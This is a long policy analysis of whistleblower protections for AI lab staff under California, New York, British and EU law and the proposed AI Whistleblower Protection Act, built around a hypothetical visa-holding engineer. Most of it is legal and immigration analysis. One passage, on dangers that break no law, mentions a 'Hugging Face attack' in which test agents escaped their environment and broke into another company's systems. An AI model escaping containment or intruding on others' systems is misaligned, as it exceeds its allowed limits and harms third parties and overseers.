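New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on the state's existing labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law suits the engineer better than California's. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report an activity they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Unlike California's law, it doesn't require that the
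danger threaten 50 casualties or that the person reporting it work in safety.

A New York employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. She can skip this step in some cases, for example if she reasonably fears that the employer would destroy evidence. She can sue for reinstatement, lost pay and, if the retaliation was wilful or malicious, punitive damages. Section 740 also lists threatening to contact the immigration authorities as retaliation.

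Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, but Illinois is another exception. Bullock and Arnold note in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) that the Illinois Whistleblower Act protects reports based on a good-faith belief that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Employees in Illinois can rely on that act without the state's AI measure, SB 315. Since 2025 the Whistleblower Act has also treated threats to contact immigration authorities as retaliation.

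None of this helps an engineer in California much, because state employment laws generally apply where the work is done. Two people who saw the same test from offices in San Francisco and New York could have quite different rights.

### Threats about immigration status

Under section 244 of California's Labor Code, reporting or threatening to report someone's suspected immigration status because she exercised an employment right counts as an adverse action against her. The protection also covers threats about relatives, including parents, cousins, uncles and aunts, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

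Section 1019 prohibits "unfair immigration-related practices" used in retaliation. According to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), these include misusing the federal E-Verify system, filing a false report with an agency, and contacting or threatening to contact immigration authorities. If an employer does any of this within 90 days of an employee exercising a Labor Code right, a court will presume retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The court can also suspend the licences of the business location involved, for up to 14 days on a first violation.

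These sections fit the nightclub worker's situation in the *Kolla's* case better than the engineer's. The government already knows the engineer's immigration status, and federal rules require the lab to report the end of her H-1B job. A lab manager would be more likely to say that the company might not be able to continue her green card case. That would not be a threat to contact anyone, so section 1019 may not apply. She could argue that the remark was ordinary retaliation under section 1102.5, but she would have to prove that he made it and why.

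An employee who loses her immigration status can still seek remedies under California employment law, except reinstatement where federal law forbids it, according to Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022). The engineer could sue from China and win damages, but a California judge couldn't give her a visa to return to her job.

### The H-1B retaliation clause

Federal immigration law has its own whistleblower clause for H-1B employers, in 8 U.S.C. 1182(n)(2)(C)(iv). An employer may not threaten, blacklist, dismiss or otherwise discriminate against a worker for disclosing what she reasonably believes is a violation of the H-1B conditions, such as the requirement to pay a set wage. Those conditions don't cover testing a model for dangerous capabilities, so the clause wouldn't protect the engineer's report.

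In other respects, it is stronger than SB 53. The worker can disclose "to any other person", which would include a journalist. The Department of Labor can fine the employer, and the government must then refuse the employer's visa and green card petitions for at least two years. A lab would take those refusals far more seriously than a $10,000 penalty, though they would also hurt its other foreign staff.

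The next clause, (v), requires the government to create a process that lets a worker who complains of retaliation look for another job in the United States, if she is otherwise eligible to stay and work. Under the regulations, USCIS may excuse a loss of H-1B status that resulted from such retaliation when a new employer petitions for her. An engineer could therefore get help with her immigration status if her lab retaliated against her for reporting that it underpaid her, but not if it retaliated against her for warning about a weapon.

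Here is how the main laws apply to her report.

| Law | Does it cover her? | What she may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes | Suspected violation of law | Government agency, manager or internal investigator | Damages, injunction |
| SB 53 (Labor Code 1107.1) | Probably, if assessing the model's risks is part of her job | Catastrophic danger or breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, manager or covered colleague who can investigate | Damages, injunction, legal fees |
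| New York Labor Law 740 | Only if she worked in New York | Suspected violation, or substantial and specific danger | Supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Federal contractor laws | Possibly, if the lab has a federal contract | Substantial and specific danger, or certain misconduct | Congress, inspector general, responsible manager and others | Complaint to inspector general, then lawsuit |
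| H-1B retaliation clause | Yes, but not for this report | Breach of H-1B conditions | Anyone | Fine and a bar on the employer's petitions |

### When the government revokes a visa

All of these laws restrain the employer. California's can't stop federal officials from acting directly against the engineer, and section 1019 exempts an employer that acts at the federal government's express and specific request.

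Under 8 U.S.C. 1201(i), the secretary of state or a consular officer can revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion". A visa is permission to travel to the United States and seek entry, so revoking it doesn't automatically end the status of a researcher already in the country, but it can make her deportable. A court can review the revocation only in a deportation case where it is the sole ground for removal. If she is abroad when her visa is revoked, she probably can't challenge the revocation in court.

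A second power also covers green card holders. The secretary of state can seek to deport noncitizens whose presence would have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", and Marco Rubio has relied on this provision against campus protesters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*.

A student newspaper and an anonymous student challenged both powers in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio*, after the government began revoking visas and arresting noncitizens over their views on Israel and Gaza. Judge Noël Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 28 August 2026 that both provisions violate the First and Fifth Amendments when the government uses them to punish protected speech.

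The government had conceded that the revocation provision restricted speech based on content and viewpoint. Its lawyer had acknowledged that the provision gave the secretary "completely unfettered, unreviewable discretion". Wise found no clear limit on that discretion in the State Department's manual, which allows revocation based on "derogatory information" but doesn't define the term. By then, the government had revoked visas over a newspaper opinion piece and over posts celebrating the killing of the commentator Charlie Kirk.

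Her reasoning would apply equally to a visa holder's public criticism of AI policy. But she only declared the plaintiffs' rights and issued no injunction, partly because only the Supreme Court may block the deportation provision with one. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 14 October, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump admin reignites court battle over student deportations based on speech*.

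A related case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, is further along. The American Association of University Professors and other academic groups sued in Massachusetts in March 2025. After a trial, Judge William Young found that officials had set out to chill pro-Palestinian speech. On 22 January 2026 he declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also ordered a "sanction" to help the groups' members quickly challenge adverse changes to their immigration status, but the First Circuit appeals court has suspended the sanction.

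By late November 2026, both sides had finished their written arguments in the appeal and were waiting for a hearing date, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* from the Knight Institute, the free-speech organisation at Columbia University that brought the case. Young's order concerned campus activism and the groups' own members, so a lab employee couldn't simply rely on it.

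The government legitimately needs to act quickly on intelligence it can't reveal, for instance against a lab employee who is passing secrets to a foreign state. Neither ruling prevents this, because both concern punishment for protected speech. An innocent employee would still struggle to show that officials had acted because of her speech rather than the intelligence, particularly if her file mentioned relatives or contacts in China.

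An engineer whose lab dismisses her could also lose much of her First Amendment defence against deportation if she stays after her grace period ends. In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), the Supreme Court held that people in the country unlawfully generally can't resist deportation by arguing that the government singled them out for their views, though it left room for an exception in outrageous cases.

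### Security clearances after *Egan*

The engineer's colleagues with security clearances can also face retaliation by the government. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a worker at a submarine base, and then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review the merits of the denial. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive branch should judge who might reveal secrets.

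Lower courts have since rejected claims that an agency withheld or revoked a clearance to punish a whistleblower, because deciding them would usually mean second-guessing the agency's security judgment. Congress prohibited such retaliation in 2014, but employees must rely mainly on agency appeals and inspectors general to enforce the ban.

A naturalised American with parents in China is especially exposed to retaliation. "Foreign influence" is one of the government's criteria for security clearances, so an official who wanted to punish her for reporting a safety concern could cite her parents and might never have to mention the report.

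*Egan* doesn't protect a lab that makes its own access decisions, even if it uses the government's clearance guidelines. An employee could still sue the lab under section 1102.5. Her case becomes harder if a federal agency has advised the lab against giving her access, as an agency might when providing the vetting help offered in NSPM-11. The lab could present that advice as an independent reason for removing her, and a judge might be unwilling to ask the agency why it gave the advice.

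### The gaps in the engineer's case

- The lab may generally dismiss her for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law and falls below SB 53's threshold.
- She loses SB 53's protection for reporting a legal danger if a court decides that assessing such risks wasn't her responsibility.
- A contractor who saw the same test would have no protection under either California law.
- She has no whistleblower protection if she takes her concern to METR or a journalist.
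- A lab can legally try to find out who sent an anonymous internal report.
- None of the laws that might cover her report lets her stay in the country while she sues.
- A manager can frighten her with a vague remark about sponsorship that may not count as an immigration threat.
- If the government revokes her visa while she is abroad, she may never get a court to examine why.
- A colleague who loses a clearance for speaking up must rely mainly on the executive branch to correct it.

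## What do British and European Union law protect?

If the engineer did the same job at her lab's London office, Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* would govern most of her case. It protects workers of any nationality in every industry in England, Wales and Scotland, including agency staff and many contractors, whom California's two laws leave out.

### When British law protects a report

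To be protected, a worker must disclose information that she reasonably believes tends to show one of the failures listed in the act, and she must reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest. The failures include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. She is still protected if her reasonable belief turns out to be wrong. Parliament dropped a requirement of good faith in 2013, so a grudge against her manager can reduce her compensation but doesn't end her protection.

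This suits the engineer better than SB 53. She wouldn't have to connect the weapons test to 50 casualties, or show that assessing such risks was her job. She could also report an honest misjudgement by the lab's scientists if it endangered people. The failure she reports can happen in any country and break any country's law, so a false statement to the US government would count even if she reported it in London.

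The act gives less protection to people who warn of unlikely disasters. It covers a danger that exists or is "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) an appeal tribunal read "likely" as probable. An engineer who thinks a model has a 2 percent chance of helping someone build a weapon would do better to argue that releasing the model already endangers people. No tribunal seems to have ruled on that argument for an AI model.

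The conditions become stricter the further from her employer a worker takes her concern. If she tells her employer or her own lawyer, she need only meet the basic test. If she tells a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body on a government list, she must also reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true and falls within that body's remit. Britain has no general AI regulator, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not appear to be on the list, so an engineer with doubts about a weapons test has no obvious official to tell.

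A report to a journalist, or to the AI Security Institute, must meet the tests for wider disclosures. Usually, the worker must already have raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably fear punishment or the destruction of evidence if she does. She must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which created these rules, has a separate route for failures of "an exceptionally serious nature". A worker who uses it need not have told her employer first, but a tribunal would still consider whether her choice of recipient was reasonable.

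### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind because Google was doing more and more work for the American and Israeli armed forces. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, she added that a non-disparagement clause in her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, but she chose to ignore it.

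On the same day, Andreas Kirsch published the clause, which came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had left earlier that month over the same military work. He wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He says he complained about it in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed.

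Staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and a few posted an emoji reading "1984". The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared action by the company. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, one of the employees argued that the public often learns of AI's harms only because staff speak out.

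On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A spokesperson added on 3 November that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires by "removing the post-termination aspect" of such clauses. New hires can therefore criticise Google after they leave but not while they work there. Google has not said whether it will amend existing contracts, as the employees want.

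Google says it has always encouraged open discussion of safety. In Paul (2026), *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, it also points to its channels for raising concerns and its policies against retaliation. An internal channel doesn't help someone who wants to warn the public, though a company has fair reasons to object to its staff attacking it in the press. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the dispute, acknowledges that employees can misjudge a risk or dislike a lawful business decision. That might justify a limit on current staff, but it is a poor argument for a lifelong one.

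Liguori is Italian, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). Since Brexit, Italians who move to Britain for a job normally need a visa, but those who settled there earlier may not. Published accounts don't give her immigration status. She is a foreign national who spoke out, but she did so the day after her last day at work.

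### Why a void clause can still deter

Section 43J of the act voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. So the clause can't stop the engineer from reporting the test in a way the act allows, even though her contract makes no exception for protected disclosures.

Section 43J leaves the rest of the clause in force. Liguori wrote that she no longer believed Google's technology would have a net positive effect on society, which is an opinion, and tribunals require a disclosure to contain some facts. Her objection to a military contract may also concern a lawful decision, and an employee's belief that a decision is immoral doesn't make it one of the failures listed in the act. Much of what DeepMind's staff want to tell the public could fall outside section 43J for one of these reasons.

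Even an engineer with a strong case would have to decide whether to speak without knowing how a tribunal would judge her belief, her choice of recipient and her reasons for going outside the company. In *43J*, the whistleblowing charity Protect calls the section "not a magic bullet" and says it is generally much harder to get protection for a disclosure to the media. The contract forbids her to criticise Google. One employee told the Post, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

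Google's promise not to enforce the clause reduces the risk for people who leave. An English court might well hold the company to that promise if a former employee had relied on it, but she would have to argue the point against Google's lawyers. She would not have to do so if Google deleted the clause. The announcement also does not reassure current staff. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes Liguori saying that people there feel watched and fear for their careers.

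Explicitly exempting safety reports from secrecy and non-disparagement terms would help people who never consult a lawyer. AIWI notes that in January 2026 the AI Safety Index, which rates companies' safety practices, gave Google and OpenAI 7 out of 10 on whether their terms leave room for such reports. Anthropic got 10 for stating explicitly that its terms do. OpenAI's staff received its old exit agreements as they left, whereas some DeepMind employees seem to have learned of their clause only when a former colleague talked about hers on the news.

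Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 will void gagging clauses that stop workers from alleging harassment or discrimination, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The rule takes effect in 2027 and won't apply to existing agreements. It wouldn't cover a warning about a model, but it could help a Chinese engineer who wanted to say publicly that her lab had shut her out because of her nationality.

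### The EU directive

Directive 2019/1937, the EU Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must put into its own law. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report a breach of EU law they learned of through work, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns an area of law the directive covers.

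Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. A worker may instead report directly to a public authority, which has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. Both the company and the authority must keep the worker's identity confidential, with narrow exceptions for investigations and court proceedings.

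She is protected if she goes to the press after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action in time. She can also go directly to the press if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or to think that an authority would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to deal with the breach. The directive gives a risk of irreversible damage as an example of such a danger, which might cover the release of model weights because nobody can recall them once they are online.

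A contract can't waive these rights. The directive protects someone who reports a breach of law from liability for disclosing confidential information, if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal that breach. She also isn't liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. The directive is clearer than American trade-secret law about saving the two files the engineer might want.

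The EU rule on proof may help a researcher most. Once she shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the court must presume the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had properly justified grounds. In California she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. In Britain, an employee with too little service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal must prove that her disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal.

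The directive bans every form of retaliation and lists 15 examples, including dismissal, demotion, intimidation, a bad reference and blacklisting across an industry. Blacklisting would matter greatly to someone who needs a new sponsor.

### Could "permit" mean a residence permit?

The directive's list also includes "cancellation of a licence or permit". Read literally, this could cover a residence permit. The list only gives examples, and the ban extends to indirect retaliation. A lawyer could therefore argue that a lab retaliates if it gets the authorities to cancel an employee's permit because of her report.

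The argument is weaker against the immigration authority itself. Under the directive, retaliation must happen in a work-related context and be prompted by the report. An official who withdraws a permit because the holder has no job is responding to her unemployment, even if the lab dismissed her unlawfully. The item on permits also comes straight after the cancellation of a contract for goods or services, which suggests the drafters were thinking of business and professional licences. No court seems to have decided the question, and an engineer would be unwise to rely on the wider reading.

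### The AI Act and the AI Office

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. Before then, the directive protected people who reported concerns about an AI model only if their report also involved a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Staff at companies that make hiring or medical software will have fewer breaches to report until those duties apply. The delay matters less at a frontier lab, because the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

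Developers of the most capable of these models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The EU can fine a developer that gives it misleading information. If the engineer's lab offered the model in Europe and had sent the same test report to the EU, her concern would probably qualify as a suspected breach.

The directive doesn't protect workers who report a danger that breaks no EU rule, though fewer dangers fall into this gap because there is a duty to reduce systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. Under the code, one sign of a healthy safety culture is that a lab doesn't punish workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The AI Office can therefore raise such punishment with a lab, but a dismissed engineer can't bring a claim under the code.

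In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online channel for people with a professional connection to a model's developer. They can report in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

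### Losing a sponsored job

Neither British nor EU law lets a worker who reports a safety concern stay in the country until her case ends. A British employer must tell the Home Office within ten working days that it has stopped sponsoring someone on a Skilled Worker visa. The Home Office then normally shortens the visa to 60 days from the date of its letter, unless the visa already expires sooner. If she makes a new visa application before the visa expires, she can stay while the Home Office considers it, but she normally can't start the new job until the application is approved.

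The EU Blue Card, a permit for highly qualified workers from outside the EU, is more generous. A holder can generally be unemployed for up to three months before a country may withdraw the card, or six months if she has held it for at least two years. Countries can allow longer. Ireland and Denmark don't take part, so an engineer in a lab's Dublin office depends on Irish permit rules.

| | H-1B in the United States | Skilled Worker in Britain | EU Blue Card |
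|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find new work | Up to 60 days | Normally 60 days | At least 3 months, or 6 after two years with the card |
| When the time starts | When the job ends | The date of the Home Office letter | When unemployment starts, adding earlier spells |
| Starting the next job | Usually once the employer files a petition | Usually after a new visa is approved | In the first year, the country may check the new job first |

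The British period can be longer in practice, because the letter may arrive weeks after the dismissal. The American period could disappear if the Department of Homeland Security adopts its proposed rule. Some researchers in Britain avoid the problem with a Global Talent visa, which doesn't depend on an employer. EU citizens working in another member state need no work visa.

British law lets a worker dismissed for whistleblowing apply for interim relief within seven days. If the tribunal thinks she is likely to win and the employer won't take her back, it can order her contract to continue for pay and benefits until the final hearing. It isn't clear whether this would oblige the lab to keep sponsoring her or the Home Office to let her keep her visa. The EU directive also requires member states to offer interim relief, under their own procedures.

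### Working abroad for an American lab

American employment law gives an engineer in London little protection. California's protections wouldn't normally apply to her, and US appeals courts have refused to apply the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank retaliation bans outside the United States. She could still send a tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid awards to whistleblowers living in other countries. The award might be large, but the commission couldn't protect her job or her British visa.

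She could also report to the EU's AI Office, but it is not a prescribed person under British law, so her protection in Britain would depend on the stricter tests for wider disclosures. British law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to disclose a trade secret without authority in order to benefit a foreign power. It seems unlikely that Parliament meant this to cover reporting a dangerous model to a friendly regulator, but she should see a lawyer before sending documents.

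Her colleague in Zurich has less protection. Switzerland is not in the EU, and its parliament rejected a whistleblower law in 2020. A retaliatory dismissal can be abusive under Swiss law, but it still ends the job, and compensation is limited to six months' pay. Swiss courts generally expect an employee to report to her employer first, then to the authorities, and to the public only as a last resort. Swiss criminal law also forbids revealing business secrets to foreign authorities or companies, so reporting to US or EU authorities could put her at risk of prosecution.

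European law gives an engineer in San Francisco somewhere to report safety concerns but almost no protection. The AI Act covers models sold in Europe wherever a company trains them, so the AI Office could act on her information, although export controls limit what she may send. The EU Whistleblower Directive doesn't bind her employer in California. British employment law wouldn't normally cover her either, unless she were on a temporary posting from London and kept strong ties to her job there.

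## What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act change?

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA), a U.S. Senate bill, would forbid employers from punishing people who report certain dangers and offences involving AI. It would apply in every state, giving the engineer in San Francisco and a colleague in New York the same protection, and it has no citizenship or immigration test.

### What an employee could report

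The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The person reporting only has to reasonably believe that the conduct qualifies.

An AI security vulnerability is any security failure or lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. "Emerging" means comparable to the best systems of the time, which fits a frontier lab's newest model. A lapse counts even if it is legal and nothing has been stolen. For example, an engineer could report that 300 people can copy the weights without setting off an alarm.

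The AWPA would protect people who warn about spies as well as unsafe models. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's security is the kind of warning the bill's definition describes. He might still have had to argue that he told the right person, because the bill covers internal reports only to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can act on them, and a board member may not fit. The bill wouldn't have covered sharing a document with outside researchers.

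A researcher's report of pressure from her home government fits the definition less well. If an official asks her parents which colleagues can copy the weights, she would be reporting a threat, but perhaps no lapse by the lab. She could argue that the official was recruiting an illegal foreign agent, which would bring her report under "AI violation". But if the lab then took her off sensitive work, it could say it did so because of the pressure on her family, not because she reported it.

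An AI violation includes any breach of federal law or regulations related to the development, deployment or use of AI. Knowingly giving the government a false report about a weapons test would qualify. The term also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law.

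### Dangers that break no law

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to explain why dangers that break no law matter. If an OpenAI employee had noticed beforehand that the agents could escape from their test environment and had told a government agency, it is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee, because running a test with weak containment may not violate any statute. Once the agents had broken into another company's systems, there was clearly something to report, but it was too late for a warning to prevent the break-in.

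The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the federal employees' Whistleblower Protection Act, so judges have decades of cases to draw on. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Unlike SB 53's standard, this one has no minimum number of casualties. But the court also said the standard doesn't protect warnings of harm that would occur only in speculative or improbable conditions. An engineer who sees a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe might therefore have some of the same trouble she would have in Britain.

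The AWPA adds a condition that the older law lacks: the employer must have failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a paper written for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) urge Congress to delete this condition. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the lab's response, which no comparable federal law requires. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a lab could point to almost any action, such as adding a filter that its own staff consider easy to get around.

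They somewhat overstate the burden, because the engineer would only have to prove that she reasonably believed the response was inadequate, not that it was. The condition could do more harm to the first person who notices a danger. If she finds the problem on Monday morning and tells her manager that afternoon, the lab hasn't yet had time to respond, adequately or not. A judge might protect her anyway, but the lab could argue from the literal wording that she had reported a danger but not a violation. Deleting the condition would remove that argument, and it is hard to see what the public would lose.

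### Who can report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors in any job. The engineer would have the same protection whether she designed the weapons test or only maintained the software it ran on. Contractors would benefit considerably, since neither California law covers them. Few of them would be visa holders, though, because someone on an H-1B can't ordinarily work as a freelancer.

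Workers placed at a lab by a staffing firm would get less protection. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a worker for work. If the staffing firm pays her, the bill would bar the firm from retaliating against her, but the lab might not count as her employer. Even a report to the lab manager who supervises her might not qualify as an internal report.

The bill would protect employees who report outside the company to the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect employees who testify or help with an official investigation. It would not protect them for telling a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

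The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If the engineer sent controlled technology abroad without a licence, or broke into an executive's files to find evidence, the lab could argue that she had lost her protection. The bill doesn't specify which documents she may copy.

### Complaints, courts and pay

Someone who suffered retaliation would first have to complain to the Department of Labor. The bill adopts the procedure of an aviation whistleblower statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), including its rules of proof. The engineer would have to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The lab would then have to justify the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence, as in California.

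The aviation statute allows 90 days to file the complaint, and someone else may file it for her. The department must then investigate within 60 days. If investigators find reasonable cause, the department can order the employer to take her back while the case continues, and the employer's objections don't suspend the order. This could save her H-1B status, but the department often takes much longer than 60 days, and judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same procedure.

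If the department hasn't made a final decision after 180 days, and she hasn't caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. That wait is three times as long as her grace period.

The six-year filing period described in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies only to the court case, which depends on a timely complaint to the department. The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after a whistleblower knew or should have known the relevant facts, and sets an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as allowing whichever of the first two periods ends later. That would explain the ten-year limit, but the wording doesn't clearly support their reading. A whistleblower would be safer suing within three years of learning the facts.

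Under the Act, an employee who wins her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If she had been forced to leave the country, the lab might argue that it owes nothing for the months when she couldn't lawfully have worked. It could cite *Hoffman Plastic Compounds v. NLRB* (2002), in which the Supreme Court refused back pay under labour law to a man who had never had permission to work in the United States. Her case would be stronger than his because she had a valid visa until the lab dismissed her.

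No contract could waive the rights in the Act, and an employer couldn't force a whistleblower into arbitration before she sought relief. Arbitration is usually private, so this would also make it harder for a lab to keep a retaliation case from the public.

The table compares the engineer's position in California today with her position under the bill.

| Situation | California law today | With the AWPA as well |
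|---|---|---|
| She suspects that the lab lied to the US government | Protected | Protected, with double back pay |
| She thinks the lab is ignoring a serious but lawful danger | Protected only if the danger is catastrophic and assessing such risks is part of her job | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab failed to respond appropriately |
| She reports that the weights are easy to steal | Usually protected only if she suspects a breach of the law | Protected |
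| An independent contractor reports the test | Not protected | Protected |
| She tells METR or a journalist | Not protected | Not protected |
| She loses her job and has 60 days to find a sponsor | A judge might order the lab to take her back in time | The Department of Labor might also order it, but no new right to stay |

The bill would also forbid the lab from blacklisting her or discriminating against her after she leaves. That could help if a manager warned a prospective sponsor about her and she found out.

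### Changes that AIWI and CARMA want

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but, alongside a separate proposal on immigration status, want it strengthened to cover breaches of state AI law and reports to state regulators. A careless test report may breach SB 53 without being a federal crime. As the bill stands, the engineer could complain about such a report under the AWPA only by arguing that the lab had also mishandled a danger. Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, or who help a colleague report.

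They also want to protect outside evaluators whom a lab has given access under a written agreement. An evaluator may discover that a lab published only its favorable results, but the lab doesn't employ her and can end her access. Congress has had to widen whistleblower protection before. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley complained in 2010 that the Department of Labor had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. This amendment would still not protect an academic who tests a public model without an agreement.

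Another amendment would count equity as part of lost pay. The median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and 44 to 57 percent of that is equity. Double back pay for one lost year would be about $1.1 million if a court counted the equity and roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if it didn't. Judges might well leave it out, since a California court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

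Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does. This would make retaliation easier to prove, though the employer could still rebut the presumption. It would help less if the employer waited more than 90 days to retaliate.

These protections would not help someone whose contract scares her out of reporting. The ban on waivers would protect the engineer if the lab tried to enforce a secrecy agreement against her for making a protected report, but the lab could keep the agreement in its standard terms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed the same problem with Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. A company can break the rule by imposing an agreement that discourages reports, even if nobody can show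 that the agreement stopped anyone from reporting.

Sayidali and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the amendments, report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024. In one, J.P. Morgan Securities paid an $18 million penalty over agreements it had asked clients to sign. An equivalent rule in the AWPA would let the government act against a contract like OpenAI's old exit terms before anyone had to risk their shares by breaking it. Companies still write such terms despite the SEC's rule, so an AWPA rule would reduce the problem but not end it.

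Gitau and colleagues also want the Department of Labor to be able to fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A lab would notice a fine that large, but it could treat even a generous payment to one engineer as a business expense. Still, 1 percent seems excessive when one manager demotes a colleague out of spite, so Congress would need to tell the department how to set smaller fines. Gitau and colleagues also propose criminal penalties of up to five years in prison for someone who knowingly and wilfully retaliates against a person for reporting a serious public danger.

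Their most contested amendment may be the one protecting employees who go public. An employee would be protected if the official channels had failed, if she reasonably believed there was an imminent and serious danger, or if she reasonably expected that using those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Classified information would stay excluded. They call protection for direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in the United States, which isn't quite right, because in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that his agency was cutting protection on flights. But he was a federal employee, and an AI lab could argue that its secrets are more valuable to a rival than the information he disclosed.

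### Objections to the bill

Frontier labs seem to have said little publicly against the AWPA itself. An employer's likely objections come from the Act's wording and from disputes over similar laws.

One objection is that the bill reaches far beyond AI labs. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial guide, notes that it covers machine learning inside a company's ordinary business processes, although it excludes common products such as word processors. The bill covers any breach of federal law related to the use of AI, so a payroll clerk could bring a claim over overtime that an AI system had miscalculated. Supporters can fairly reply that a hospital's unsafe AI also endangers people and that its staff deserve protection too, but this doesn't justify covering every legal breach connected with AI. Congress could narrow that part without weakening the protection for reports of serious danger.

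Employers may also fear that a poor performer will file a safety report to avoid dismissal. The bill would make that person harder to dismiss, because the lab would need clear and convincing evidence that it had other reasons. A lab that records performance problems when they occur should usually have that evidence, but its case would rightly be much weaker if a manager documented them only after the report.

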